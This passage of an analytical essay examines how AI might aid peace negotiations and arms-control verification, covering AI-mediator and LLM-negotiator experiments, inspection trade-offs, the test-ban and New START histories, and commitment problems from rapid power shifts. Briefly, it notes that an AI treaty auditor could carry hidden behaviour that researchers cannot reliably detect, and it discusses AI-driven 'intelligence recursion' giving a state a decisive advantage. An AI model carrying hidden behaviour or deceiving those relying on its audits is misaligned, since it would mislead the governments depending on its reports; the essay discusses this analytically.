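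Both people accepted the revised deal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87 percent. In nine pairs only one accepted, and in one pair neither did. On a seven-point scale, people who had the AI mediator rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 on average, against 4.90 in the control group. They gave higher ratings for fairness (5.55 against 4.84) and for the negotiation process (5.84 against 5.20), and they were more likely to think the other side was satisfied. The two groups' ratings of whether the deal was clear and workable did not differ significantly.

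The revised deals kept the original price in 73 of the 75 pairs. They added other terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the 75 original deals had included anything beyond the price, while every revised deal did. Public recognition or promotion, which the buyer's business could offer at little cost, came up most often in the interviews.

For a dispute between states, the most important detail is that the model found other things for the pairs to agree on but left the price unchanged. In the province example, the price corresponds to A's share, which is what A and B would fight over. The model's help was also not offered to pairs that had failed to reach a deal, so the experiment is not evidence that an AI mediator could rescue talks that are breaking down.

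The size of the benefit is uncertain too. Yang and Nyarko point out that the control group had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention or from hearing a proposal described as good for both sides. They measured how people felt about the terms, not what the terms were worth. The stakes were also small, and participants were told that they were not competing with each other for the bonus, whereas rival states usually believe that they are competing.

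Even so, the acceptance rate is far higher than with older software. In a 1997 study that Yang and Nyarko describe, a program suggested improvements to 14 pairs with inefficient deals, and only three pairs ended up with a better one. In a later study using a system called Inspire, 21 of 163 such pairs did. These programs relied on numerical preferences that people entered before negotiating, but those preferences often changed along the way. People also had to resume bargaining with each other to get the improvement, which many found unpleasant. A language model can ask about current preferences in ordinary conversation and write the new deal itself. People may also accept its proposal more readily than the same one from an opponent, since they judge terms more favourably when a neutral party suggests them.

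### Why a first deal makes people more open

Before the price is settled, a buyer who urgently needs the domain for a product launch will hide the deadline, because the seller could hold out for more money. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the seller can admit to wanting a quick sale too. Neither can end up worse off, because either can insist on the original deal.

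Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang that supports this explanation. Suppliers competing for a contract knew which location the buyer would like most, which was also the cheapest for them to serve. When asked before the auction, they recommended it only 42 percent of the time, because revealing it would have pushed the price down. Suppliers who had already won at a fixed price recommended it 94 percent of the time.

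Two states on the edge of war have no first deal to fall back on. If talks fail they may fight, so A can use anything B reveals about its resolve to judge how much to demand. Signing a treaty first would help less than signing a contract does, because a court can hold the seller of a web domain to a contract but no court would hold A to a treaty. Suppose the two have agreed that A gets 0.62 of the province, and B then tells an AI interviewer that the damage from war would be as bad for it as losing 0.30 of the province. If A found out, it would know that B would rather let it have almost 0.90 than fight, and it could threaten war to reopen the treaty.

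Keeping the interview confidential reduces this danger, but B would have to trust both the system and whoever runs it. Even then, if the mediator suddenly suggested terms much better for A, A might guess what B had said in the interview.

The procedure therefore seems best suited to states that already have a settlement they expect to last, such as an old ceasefire or a treaty on sharing a river. It could make peace more valuable to both states in those cases. The interviewer would also be wise to ask about priorities and not about resolve. The mediator needs to know that B cares more about the ridge than the river, but not how many casualties B would accept to keep the ridge.

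### What a mediator cannot fix

States have a reason to lie even about their priorities. Suppose A and B each tell an AI mediator how much they value the river and the ridge, and the mediator chooses the best settlement that gives both the same score according to those reports. A values the river at 0.7 but could claim to value the river and the ridge equally, so that giving up the ridge looks like a large sacrifice. B could exaggerate its interest in the river in the same way.

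| What the states tell the mediator | Settlement | A's true result | B's true result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | A gets the river, B gets the ridge | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only A exaggerates | A gets the river and a sixth of the ridge | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Only B exaggerates | B gets the ridge and a sixth of the river | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Both exaggerate | Each gets half of both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

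A state that expects its rival to be honest does better by lying about its priorities. If both lie, their priorities look identical, so the mediator has no reason to suggest a trade. In this example, the states can deceive the mediator even though they trust it and it never leaks their secrets.

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, studied mediators who carry information between two sides and must get that information from them. They proved that such a mediator can't help rational states reach any outcome they couldn't reach by talking to each other directly, because the incentive to lie to the mediator cancels any advantage of having one.

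Mediation can still be useful, because real negotiators often overlook deals they could have reached, as the web domain experiment suggests. Mediators may also know things that the parties did not tell them. *Third Party Knowledge and Success in Civil War Mediation* (2020) examined peace agreements from 1989 to 2005 and found strong support for the idea that a third party's diplomatic knowledge of the disputants matters. An AI mediator with its own evidence about both states would have a similar advantage, which is one reason to be interested in intermediaries that can inspect weapons.

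A better procedure cannot entirely remove the problem of private information. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it, each of whom knows only what the object is worth to them. An ideal procedure would complete the sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, give neither person a reason to lie, let either refuse to take part, and need no money from outside. They proved that, in general, no procedure can do all of this.

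If the price a buyer pays depends on what they say the object is worth, they will understate its value. The procedure can remove this incentive by charging the buyer the lowest price the seller would accept. Likewise, to keep the seller from overstating the object's value, it has to pay the seller the highest price the buyer would pay. If the object is worth 0.8 to the buyer and 0.5 to the seller, the buyer pays 0.5 and the seller receives 0.8, so somebody else has to supply the missing 0.3.

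If each person's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this subsidy averages one-sixth per negotiation. Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure completes the sale only when the buyer values the object at least 0.25 more than the seller does. That misses 7 of every 16 worthwhile sales, but those sales would have produced the smallest gains, so only about 16 percent of the total benefit is lost.

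A dispute between states is easier to settle than a sale in one respect, because war always wastes something. If the states' only secrets are their costs of fighting, giving A 0.6 of the province, its chance of winning, leaves both better off than war, whatever those costs are. A mediator could propose this split without learning either state's costs. But A may prefer to gamble on a higher demand, as it did when it did not know B's resolve.

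Secrets about strength are harder to deal with. Suppose either state might have a strong army that its rival does not know about. A strong A would expect 0.70 from war and a strong B would expect 0.45, so no fixed split would satisfy both. The terms would have to depend on which state is strong, and a weak state would then have a reason to claim to be strong.

The impossibility result does not always hold. *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a textbook chapter, notes that it can fail when people trade divisible quantities instead of a single object. Land and water can be divided, so states may have more room to agree than the buyer and seller of one object. The chapter adds that the result also depends on how the two sides' information is related. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study when efficient trade is possible with two assets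 and secrets on both sides, which is close to the problem of the river and the ridge.

Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024), in *Shuttle Diplomacy*, are also more hopeful about mediators. In their model, the parties do not fully know at the start what a settlement is worth to them. The mediator meets each one privately, helps it gradually work this out, and proposes terms along the way. Gottardi and Mezzetti find that this always allows an efficient settlement, while mediation in a single step does not always do so. An AI interviewer could do much the same for a ministry that had never worked out its priorities, but it would not help with a government that knows what it wants and intends to hide it.

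### Language models as bargainers

Governments could also use AI to bargain for them. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, warranty and colour. Each model had its own private priorities. In some runs, the researchers gave the buyer, the seller or both a ranked list of what the other side wanted. They scored each side's result from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, its ideal deal.

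The models' written reasoning showed that they identified the other side's priorities early and fairly accurately, but they used this knowledge poorly. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The seller tended to offer what the buyer wanted without getting enough in return. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much each side cared about price.

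Before every offer, Cosentino and colleagues required each model to state what it would give and what it wanted in exchange. This did not bring the deals closer to the best available ones. When both models had the lists, it also raised the share of talks ending without a deal from 13 to 20 percent.

Sharing preferences created some value, as the two sides' combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148 when both had the lists of preferences. A rival might also be safer being open with a negotiator that fails to exploit what it learns. But no government would knowingly choose such a negotiator, and the weakness may not last. The main tests used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, and newer models are considerably more capable.

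Language models that bargain harder already do better when price is the only issue. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations between five models over ordinary goods, with each model knowing only its own price limit. The most successful model opened with an extreme price and then conceded in measured steps. It won the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. As a buyer, a model that conceded quickly won the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

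A government relying on these results would choose a tough negotiator. But when these models failed to agree, the only consequence was that no sale took place. In a crisis, an extreme opening demand could lead the other side to prepare for war, a risk that experiments about second-hand goods can't measure.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models in 9,840 negotiations between a seller and a buyer who had private information about demand. The models reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the possible gains. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution. If delay reduces the value of a deal, those extra rounds would use up 21 to 34 percent of the gains. The weakest models accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

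Liang and Xu also found that the split of the gains varied widely between models. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, buyers got 40 percent of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. In Project Deal, an Anthropic trial that they describe, AI agents traded employees' real belongings, and the more capable agents got better terms. A state that thinks its rival has a better model may therefore refuse to let AI systems negotiate, even if automated talks would give the two states more to share.

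*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) is the experiment closest to diplomacy. Six simulated countries negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's trade, and the simulation then carries out the deals and scores each country's economy. Agents using an ordinary prompted model reached agreement 75 percent of the time but scored only 57.1 out of 100. An agent that learned from the results of its earlier deals scored 68.8. Some agreements achieved little because the exporter could not produce enough to meet them. Peace negotiators face a similar problem when they agree on a withdrawal that the armies cannot carry out in time.

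### What diplomats have tried

Diplomats already use AI, but few people have measured its effect on agreements. The most detailed figures come from Bonn, where climate negotiators from nine African countries tried an AI system in July 2025. It interviewed them, pointed out perspectives they had overlooked and combined their contributions. In feedback, 91 percent said they had found insights they would otherwise have missed, and coordination time reportedly fell by 60 percent. These figures appear in the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*, which was written by the founders of the company behind the system. The negotiators were also preparing together as allies, so they had much less to hide from each other than enemies would.

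The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, built a language model for negotiations over the war in Ukraine, according to a press report quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *AI on the Battlefield and at the Peace Table* (2025). The team designed a game called Hetman's Shadow, in which Russia, Ukraine and their allies work out deals, and trained the model on data from 45 experts who played the game. The team added media analysis and specialists' answers to a questionnaire about how much different concessions were worth.

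This approach avoids asking the warring governments for honest answers. But the model learns what experts think Russia and Ukraine want, and the experts may be wrong. It could still suggest packages for human negotiators to consider. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Conflict* similarly describes the purpose of such tools as widening the range of options without replacing human judgment. The press report gives no evidence that the model has brought the two sides closer.

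In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy, told a conference in Moscow that negotiators could ask an AI system how to make an agreement reflect Russia's position better and address its concerns. He did not say which models he used, according to 24 Канал's *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. An AI system advising only Russia might find a trade that Ukraine would also like, but it might equally supply better arguments for demands that Ukraine has already rejected.

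The AI Negotiation Forum surveyed negotiators, mediators and diplomats in late 2026 and plans to discuss the findings in January 2027, which may provide better information about how diplomats use these tools. For now, access to the tools is uneven. Mathen and Sharma (2025) warn in *Re-Programming Peace* that powerful actors could use AI tools to advance their own interests in peace talks, which would undermine trust in the process. A weak state might reasonably refuse to confide in an AI mediator built by its rival or its rival's ally.

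## Checking that a rival keeps its promises

Suppose A and B have found a way to split the province, and the deal also requires both to keep missiles away from the new border. Either might still refuse to sign if it could not tell whether the other was obeying. Verification means checking only whether each side is obeying the deal. Intelligence gathering is broader, since spies need no permission and look for anything useful, including weaknesses that no treaty mentions. Enforcement means punishing a state for a violation after it has been found.

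AI could make verification cheaper and more accurate. Whether this would produce more treaties depends on why states have refused inspections in the past.

### Enough inspection, but not too much

Suppose B would gain 2 by secretly breaking the treaty and would lose 5 if A found out, perhaps because A would then build up its own forces. If A detects a violation with probability p, cheating is worth 2 − 5p to B on average, so B complies if p is at least 0.4. In general, a state complies when the chance of detection times the loss from exposure exceeds the gain from cheating. Imperfect monitoring can therefore be enough, but only if B expects A to respond to a violation, because otherwise B loses nothing by being caught.

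Inspectors must catch violations more often if they also raise false alarms. If they wrongly accused B one time in ten when it was complying, B would lose 0.5 on average by complying, and the chance of catching a real violation would have to rise to 0.5.

A could increase its chance of detecting cheating by sending more inspectors to more bases, but the inspectors would also learn things unrelated to the treaty, such as how well B guards its headquarters. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this transparency-security trade-off is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Earlier theories blamed the fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman reply that B could remove that fear by opening its bases, so theories need to explain why it so often refuses.

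Suppose the inspection level is the chance of detecting a violation, and leaked secrets reduce B's payoff by 10 times that level. If the treaty is otherwise worth 3 to B, B will accept a level of at most 0.3. A needs at least 0.4, so no treaty is possible. If the inspectors leaked half as much, B would accept up to 0.6, and both states could agree on any level from 0.4 to 0.6.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections are limited because A, the inspecting state, could use B's secrets against it. If inspections improve A's prospects in a war enough, A will prefer attacking to keeping the treaty, and it cannot credibly promise otherwise. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was, because B could allow enough access to make A nearly sure to detect it. This result assumes that enough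 access would expose any violation and that inspections cost little to run. If those assumptions hold, an AI system that reduced what else inspections revealed would address the main obstacle to a deal.

### Why Iraq and Britain kept inspectors out

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which senior American officials took as a sign that it had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed them to protect himself. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try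 to overthrow him.

Coe and Vaynman think full access would have satisfied the United States and prevented the 2003 invasion. They point out that American investigators established the truth at modest cost once inside the country. But those investigators had the support of an occupying army, so their success is weak evidence of what inspectors could have proved while Saddam still ruled.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could easily see it. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because a factory could switch quickly from making civilian aircraft to making bombers. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If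 France had known about the shortage, it might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

Together with the Cold War, these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off is not rare. It is harder to say how many more treaties states would have signed without it, because a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always cite spying as its objection.

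### Reading satellites and sensors at scale

A state that can see enough from outside doesn't need its rival's permission to check compliance. Coe and Vaynman find that American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze on strategic missiles in 1964 but limited them in the SALT I agreement of 1972, after satellites had improved. Suppose satellites alone would catch a violation by B with probability 0.2, independently of any inspectors. Inspectors would then need only a 0.25 chance of catching it to bring the total chance of detection to 0.4. At the original rate of leakage, B would lose 2.5 from these inspections, which is less than the treaty is worth, so a deal becomes possible.

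The sensors needed to check a rival's compliance already exist, and so does software that picks out vehicles, ships and buildings in images. AI could examine far more sensor data than human analysts can, and compare it with shipping records or electricity use. A treaty based on this monitoring would need a system whose rates of missed violations and false alarms both governments accept, and such a system is still only a proposal.

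False alarms could be a serious problem. If software checked 10,000 sites and wrongly flagged one in a hundred, analysts would have 100 innocent sites to investigate. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to banned weapons. He uses the case to show how hard it is to verify anything remotely without the other side's consent.

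AI may also let inspectors learn more secrets from the same access. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that better analysis makes it easier both to detect violations and to infer things the treaty does not cover. Suppose AI doubles both the chance that each visit uncovers a violation and the harm from what else each visit reveals. B would then allow half as many visits, and A would be no more likely to catch it cheating. In the example, a treaty is possible without satellites only if the harm to B from leaks is no more than 7.5 times the chance of detection. AI helps to the extent that it lowers this ratio of harm to detection. A system that tracks mobile missiles for a treaty could raise it, because the same tracks would help A destroy the missiles.

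### An inspector that reports only the answer

A trusted intermediary could avoid much of this leakage by releasing only agreed conclusions. American and Soviet negotiators gave a simple machine a similar role in the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned land-based missiles of intermediate range. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them reliably. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, but its officials eventually realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. Coe and Vaynman describe the solution, a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

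AI might extend this method to questions that need judgment, such as whether a laboratory's records are consistent with its claim to be making only vaccines. In Forethought's proposal, A and B would jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor would go through all of B's data and request anything that seemed missing. It would then send both sides its conclusions and say how confident it was that it had seen enough and that nobody had tried to mislead it. Afterwards, the operator would delete B's data from the auditor's servers.

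Such an auditor could have helped in the British case by reporting that Britain was within its limits without revealing how far below them it was. But no government uses anything like this to verify an arms treaty. Forethought considers the technology difficult because the most useful versions would have to be extremely reliable. It suggests starting with legal, financial and supply-chain audits.

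Even a perfect auditor would reveal something through its answers. If A could ask about one base after another, it could map all of B's missiles from the yes-or-no answers, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions in advance. A would also find it hard to act on a violation the auditor reported. If B denied it, A could not show its allies the evidence without breaking the promise of confidentiality.

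### Three inspections or seven

The dispute over a nuclear test ban is a good case for judging how much improved sensors can achieve. In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War recommended a network of about 170 monitoring posts. Instruments could detect explosions in the air fairly easily, but they could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors.

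For a time the United States asked for 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. According to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, the idea was to sample 20 percent of unidentified tremors, which implies about 100 of them a year. The Soviet Union offered three inspections. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that it withdrew the offer in November 1961 and complained that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had lowered its request to seven, and the Soviet Union was again willing to discuss two or three. Kennedy was prepared to consider six or even five, but neither side moved far enough to reach agreement. Daley points out that both sides' numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept.

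The fewer unexplained tremors there were, the better the chance that inspections would find a secret test. If a test looked like one of 100 tremors and inspectors picked sites at random, three inspections would have had a 3% chance of finding it and seven would have had a 7% chance. If better analysis had cut the number of suspicious tremors to five, three inspections would have had a 60% chance. In such a case, AI that was good at telling earthquakes from explosions would help more than dozens of extra inspections.

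Better analysis would have made it easier to tell underground tests from earthquakes. In 1959 Carl Romney, a seismologist working for the US Air Force, told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report that the true figure was about zero. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the proposed network.

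AI could not have corrected all of this at the time, because scientists had very little data. When the experts met in 1958, the United States had carried out only one contained underground test. It set off eight more underground explosions that October, but only two produced seismic data good enough for judging the network. An AI system for detecting treaty violations may also lack data, because there are few confirmed violations to train it on.

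Fear of exposure was another reason Moscow resisted inspections. Khrushchev later wrote that if the Soviets had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The fear had a basis, since Eisenhower had seen inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. In March 1963, the Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that proposals for "black-box" detection, using sealed automatic seismic stations, had made a settlement seem possible before the talks stalled again. These stations would have recorded only tremors and revealed much less than foreign inspectors, but the Americans still wanted inspectors as well.

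In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground, where a ban would have needed inspections. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Governments did not agree on the text of a comprehensive ban until 1996, more than 25 years after monitoring had become good enough by the American standard of 1963. The American military had wanted to keep testing anyway, and in April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the country needed an energetic test programme to stay ahead in nuclear weapons. Better monitoring was therefore not enough to produce a full ban, although poor verification had helped to prevent one earlier.

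### What ended New START

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Verification was one of its strengths. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses* describes a system of 18 inspections a year and data exchanges twice a year, although inspections stopped in 2020. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

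Verification was probably not the main obstacle, because the two governments could have gone back to methods they had already used. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, instead blames Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that China's nuclear build-up was making the US arsenal inadequate. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the main limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but FAS's *The Aftermath* reports that he apparently did not respond formally before the deadline.

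This is like a fall in the treaty's value in the earlier example. With the leaks already halved, B would accept inspections up to 0.6 if the treaty were worth 3. If it were worth only 1, B would accept no more than 0.2, which is too little to deter cheating. Better inspection technology could make up for some of this loss, but it could not make the United States content with a limit that left China free to build.

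AI might be more useful if China joined the talks. Weisiger notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that combining monitoring with security is harder for relatively small nuclear forces. A country with a few dozen missiles has good reason to hide them, because a rival that knew all their locations might hope to destroy them in one attack. An AI intermediary that could confirm the number of missiles without revealing where they are would reduce that danger. China's arsenal is no longer that small, but the same concern would apply to India, Pakistan or North Korea.

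### Why AI is hard to limit

States may also want to limit AI itself, particularly if they fear that it will give a rival a sudden military lead. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why this would be harder than limiting missiles. They examined how easily an observer could tell the military version of each of 24 technologies from the civilian one, and how widely armies and businesses used it. Inspectors need more access when the two versions look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

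| | Few uses | Used throughout armies and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Warships, aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

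Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. A reactor can make fuel for power stations or for bombs, but inspectors who visit one learn little about the country's tanks. But to find out whether an AI system is for planning deliveries or air strikes, inspectors might need to examine its code and training data, which could reveal secrets about many other weapons and products.

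The evidence comes from case studies, and Vaynman and Volpe had to judge how to classify each technology. A technology's classification can also change over time. In the 1960s the superpowers launched military missiles and civilian space rockets from similar sites. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in remote underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart.

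Vaynman and Volpe hope to do something similar for AI. In their chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, they propose a cartel of leading states and companies, and reject an international AI agency modelled on the nuclear one. The cartel's members would give military AI systems recognisable features, such as special chips or a cryptographic mark, and audit one another. Other countries would have to adopt the same standards to buy advanced military AI. The obvious weakness is that a state with a secret weapons programme could leave the mark off. The cartel would have to deter this, and its members would need to trust each other's audits.

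A rule may be easier to verify if it does not distinguish between civilian and military uses. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been simple to verify but ruinous for their economies. Daley considers a much cheaper rule, under which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. Inspectors would not need to know what the system was for. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, and laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that were hard to alter without leaving traces. Chips could use cryptography to prove how much computation they had performed without revealing the training method.

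This would give each side some warning of what the other was building, but it would not limit what either could build. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger, because developers find ways to do more with less of it. Daley thinks a country expecting to win a lasting monopoly would have no reason to warn its rival. He assumes, without trying to show it, that both countries want an agreement. Lewis doubts they do and says China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss the risks of AI seriously with the United States.

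Vaynman and Volpe suggest in their 2023 article that states could regulate what others do with AI rather than what they possess. The effects of an attack are easier to observe than the contents of a computer, but they can be observed only after the damage is done. Some promises about behaviour are just as hard to check as limits on possession. Perry World House notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons, though they have made no formal commitments. To verify such a promise, a rival would have to inspect a nuclear command system, which any government would be extremely reluctant to allow.

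### Hidden sites, forged records and suspect inspectors

An AI auditor can read everything that B gives it and still miss a laboratory that B never mentioned. Searching can't quite prove that no such laboratory exists, but the compliance condition requires only a good enough chance of finding it. If a secret programme takes five years to produce anything useful and has a 0.1 chance of exposure each year, the chance of catching it in time is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, which is just enough in the earlier example. This reasoning works well for battleships and uranium plants but badly for software that B could convert to military use in a week.

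A state can also feed the inspector false data. At the 1958 conference, Western scientists objected to seismic stations run by the other side because someone could switch a few wires and make an explosion look like an earthquake. AI may allow far more elaborate forgeries, including years of consistent emails and laboratory records. Forethought acknowledges that an institution manipulating its data is much harder to check than an honest one, and suggests building prototypes that try to detect whether their surroundings are real. A better safeguard may be to compare B's records with evidence that B doesn't control, such as satellite images or its suppliers' accounts. B would then have to make its forgeries match that evidence without knowing what A had seen.

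The two governments would also have to agree on who builds the auditor. If an American company trained it, China could reasonably suspect that it would pass secrets to Washington or overlook American violations. Iraq's experience with the CIA shows that such fears can be justified even when the inspectors officially work for the United Nations. Forethought suggests finding ways to show both parties exactly which code is running on a computer in the room with them. Knowing which AI model is running would help, but it would not reveal everything the model might do, because researchers still cannot reliably find hidden behaviour in large models. A simple sensor, like the one at the Soviet missile factory, is therefore preferable whenever it is enough to check compliance.

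Finally, many of these schemes depend on cryptography, which can turn out to be weaker than experts thought. A digital signature shows that a record came from a particular chip or sensor and that nobody has changed it. In 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens published an attack that broke one version of the Rainbow signature scheme in a weekend on a laptop. Researchers had known about Rainbow since 2005, and it was a finalist to become a new American standard for signatures. AI might make such weaknesses easier to find. If a state found one in a treaty's signature system and kept it secret, it could forge records that looked authentic.

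Rainbow was still a candidate, so the discovery probably did more good than harm. Treaty negotiators could ask AI systems to search for weaknesses before choosing a method, and could require two unrelated signatures on each record so that a forger would have to break both. Secrets are harder to protect, because if A copies B's encrypted files today and learns to decrypt them in 2030, B cannot take them back. B would be safer if the auditor ran inside B's own building and only the final report left, but B would then physically control the machine inspecting it, which would make forgery easier.

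## Shifts of power and the incentive to attack early

Suppose AI gave states A and B perfect knowledge of each other's strength and resolve, and inspectors who never missed a violation. They could still go to war if both knew that B would soon be much stronger. B would make concessions to avoid an attack while it was weak. But it could hand over only what it already had, and A would have little reason to trust its promises about how it would act once strong.

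### A war without secrets

Suppose A and B share the province for two periods, today and tomorrow, and the whole province is worth 1 in each. If they fight today, the winner keeps all of it for both periods, but if they fight tomorrow, the winner gets all of it only for tomorrow. A would win a war today with probability p1 and a war tomorrow with probability p2, and both states know these probabilities. Fighting reduces A's payoff by a in either period.

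War today is worth 2p1 − a to A. If A waits, the most B can give it today is the whole province, worth 1. Tomorrow B will offer A just enough to stop it from fighting, which is p2 − a. So even if B concedes everything today, A attacks when

2p1 − a > 1 + p2 − a,

or 2p1 − p2 > 1. The cost of fighting drops out because it lowers both what A gains from war today and what B has to offer tomorrow.

Suppose A would win today with probability 0.8 and fighting costs it 0.10, so that war today is worth 1.50.

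| A's chance of winning tomorrow | What B will give A tomorrow | What B must give A today to avoid war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Peace |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Peace |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Peace, but only just |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.10 | War, because B has only 1 to give |

In the last row, both states would prefer a deal that gave A 0.8 of the province in each period to a war today. The deal would be worth 1.60 to A and 0.40 to B. War today is worth 1.50 to A and, if fighting costs B 0.15, 0.25 to B. But tomorrow A would accept 0.40 rather than fight, so B would have no reason to hand over the promised 0.8. A foresees this and attacks today. Better forecasts would not prevent the war, because neither state is mistaken about anything.

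In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017), Kai Quek tested the mechanism with laboratory volunteers and found that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. The volunteers risked very little, so the experiments are better evidence about how people reason than about how often governments would attack.

The result also depends on which state has more bargaining power tomorrow. In the table, B makes tomorrow's offer and keeps all that the two states save by not fighting. If A could claim those savings, it would get 0.65 tomorrow even with a 0.5 chance of winning, and it would keep the peace. It would attack only if that chance fell below 0.35. An arrangement that reliably gave the declining state a good share of tomorrow's savings would therefore prevent some of these wars.

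### Why size and speed matter

Powell derives a more general condition for states that expect to deal with each other indefinitely. War is unavoidable if power shifts between one period and the next by more than the two states save by not fighting. Suppose war destroys a fraction d of the province's value, and both states care about the future almost as much as the present. A then attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). This threshold is one-third if war destroys a quarter of the value, and one-ninth if it destroys a tenth. Technology that makes war less destructive therefore makes smaller shifts in power enough to cause war.

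A shift of the same size is safer if it happens slowly. Suppose there are three periods, and A's chance of winning starts at 0.7 and ends at 0.5. War today is worth 3 × 0.7 − 0.10, or 2.00, to A. If A's chance falls by 0.1 each period, war tomorrow will still be worth 1.10 to A, so B will have to give A that much over the last two periods. B can also give A up to 1 today, for a total of up to 2.10, which is enough to avoid a war. But if the whole fall comes tomorrow, B will have to give A only 0.90 over the last two periods. Peace is then worth at most 1.90 to A, less than war today, so A attacks.

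Powell shows that surprise attacks involve the same problem. If A keeps talking instead of attacking, B gets a chance to strike first, which harms A much as a sudden loss of strength would.

### The argument applied to AI

Economic growth usually changes the balance of power over decades, which leaves time to renegotiate. AI might change it much faster. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems do AI research without human help. AI already assists human researchers, but a state that fully automated the work might turn a lead of a few months into one that its rivals could not close. It could then invent and deploy new weapons faster than its rivals could respond. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

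The case for expecting an early attack has four premises:

1. AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Its rivals would see this coming.
3. They would not believe any promise of restraint.
4. They could stop it by attacking early, at a cost worth paying.

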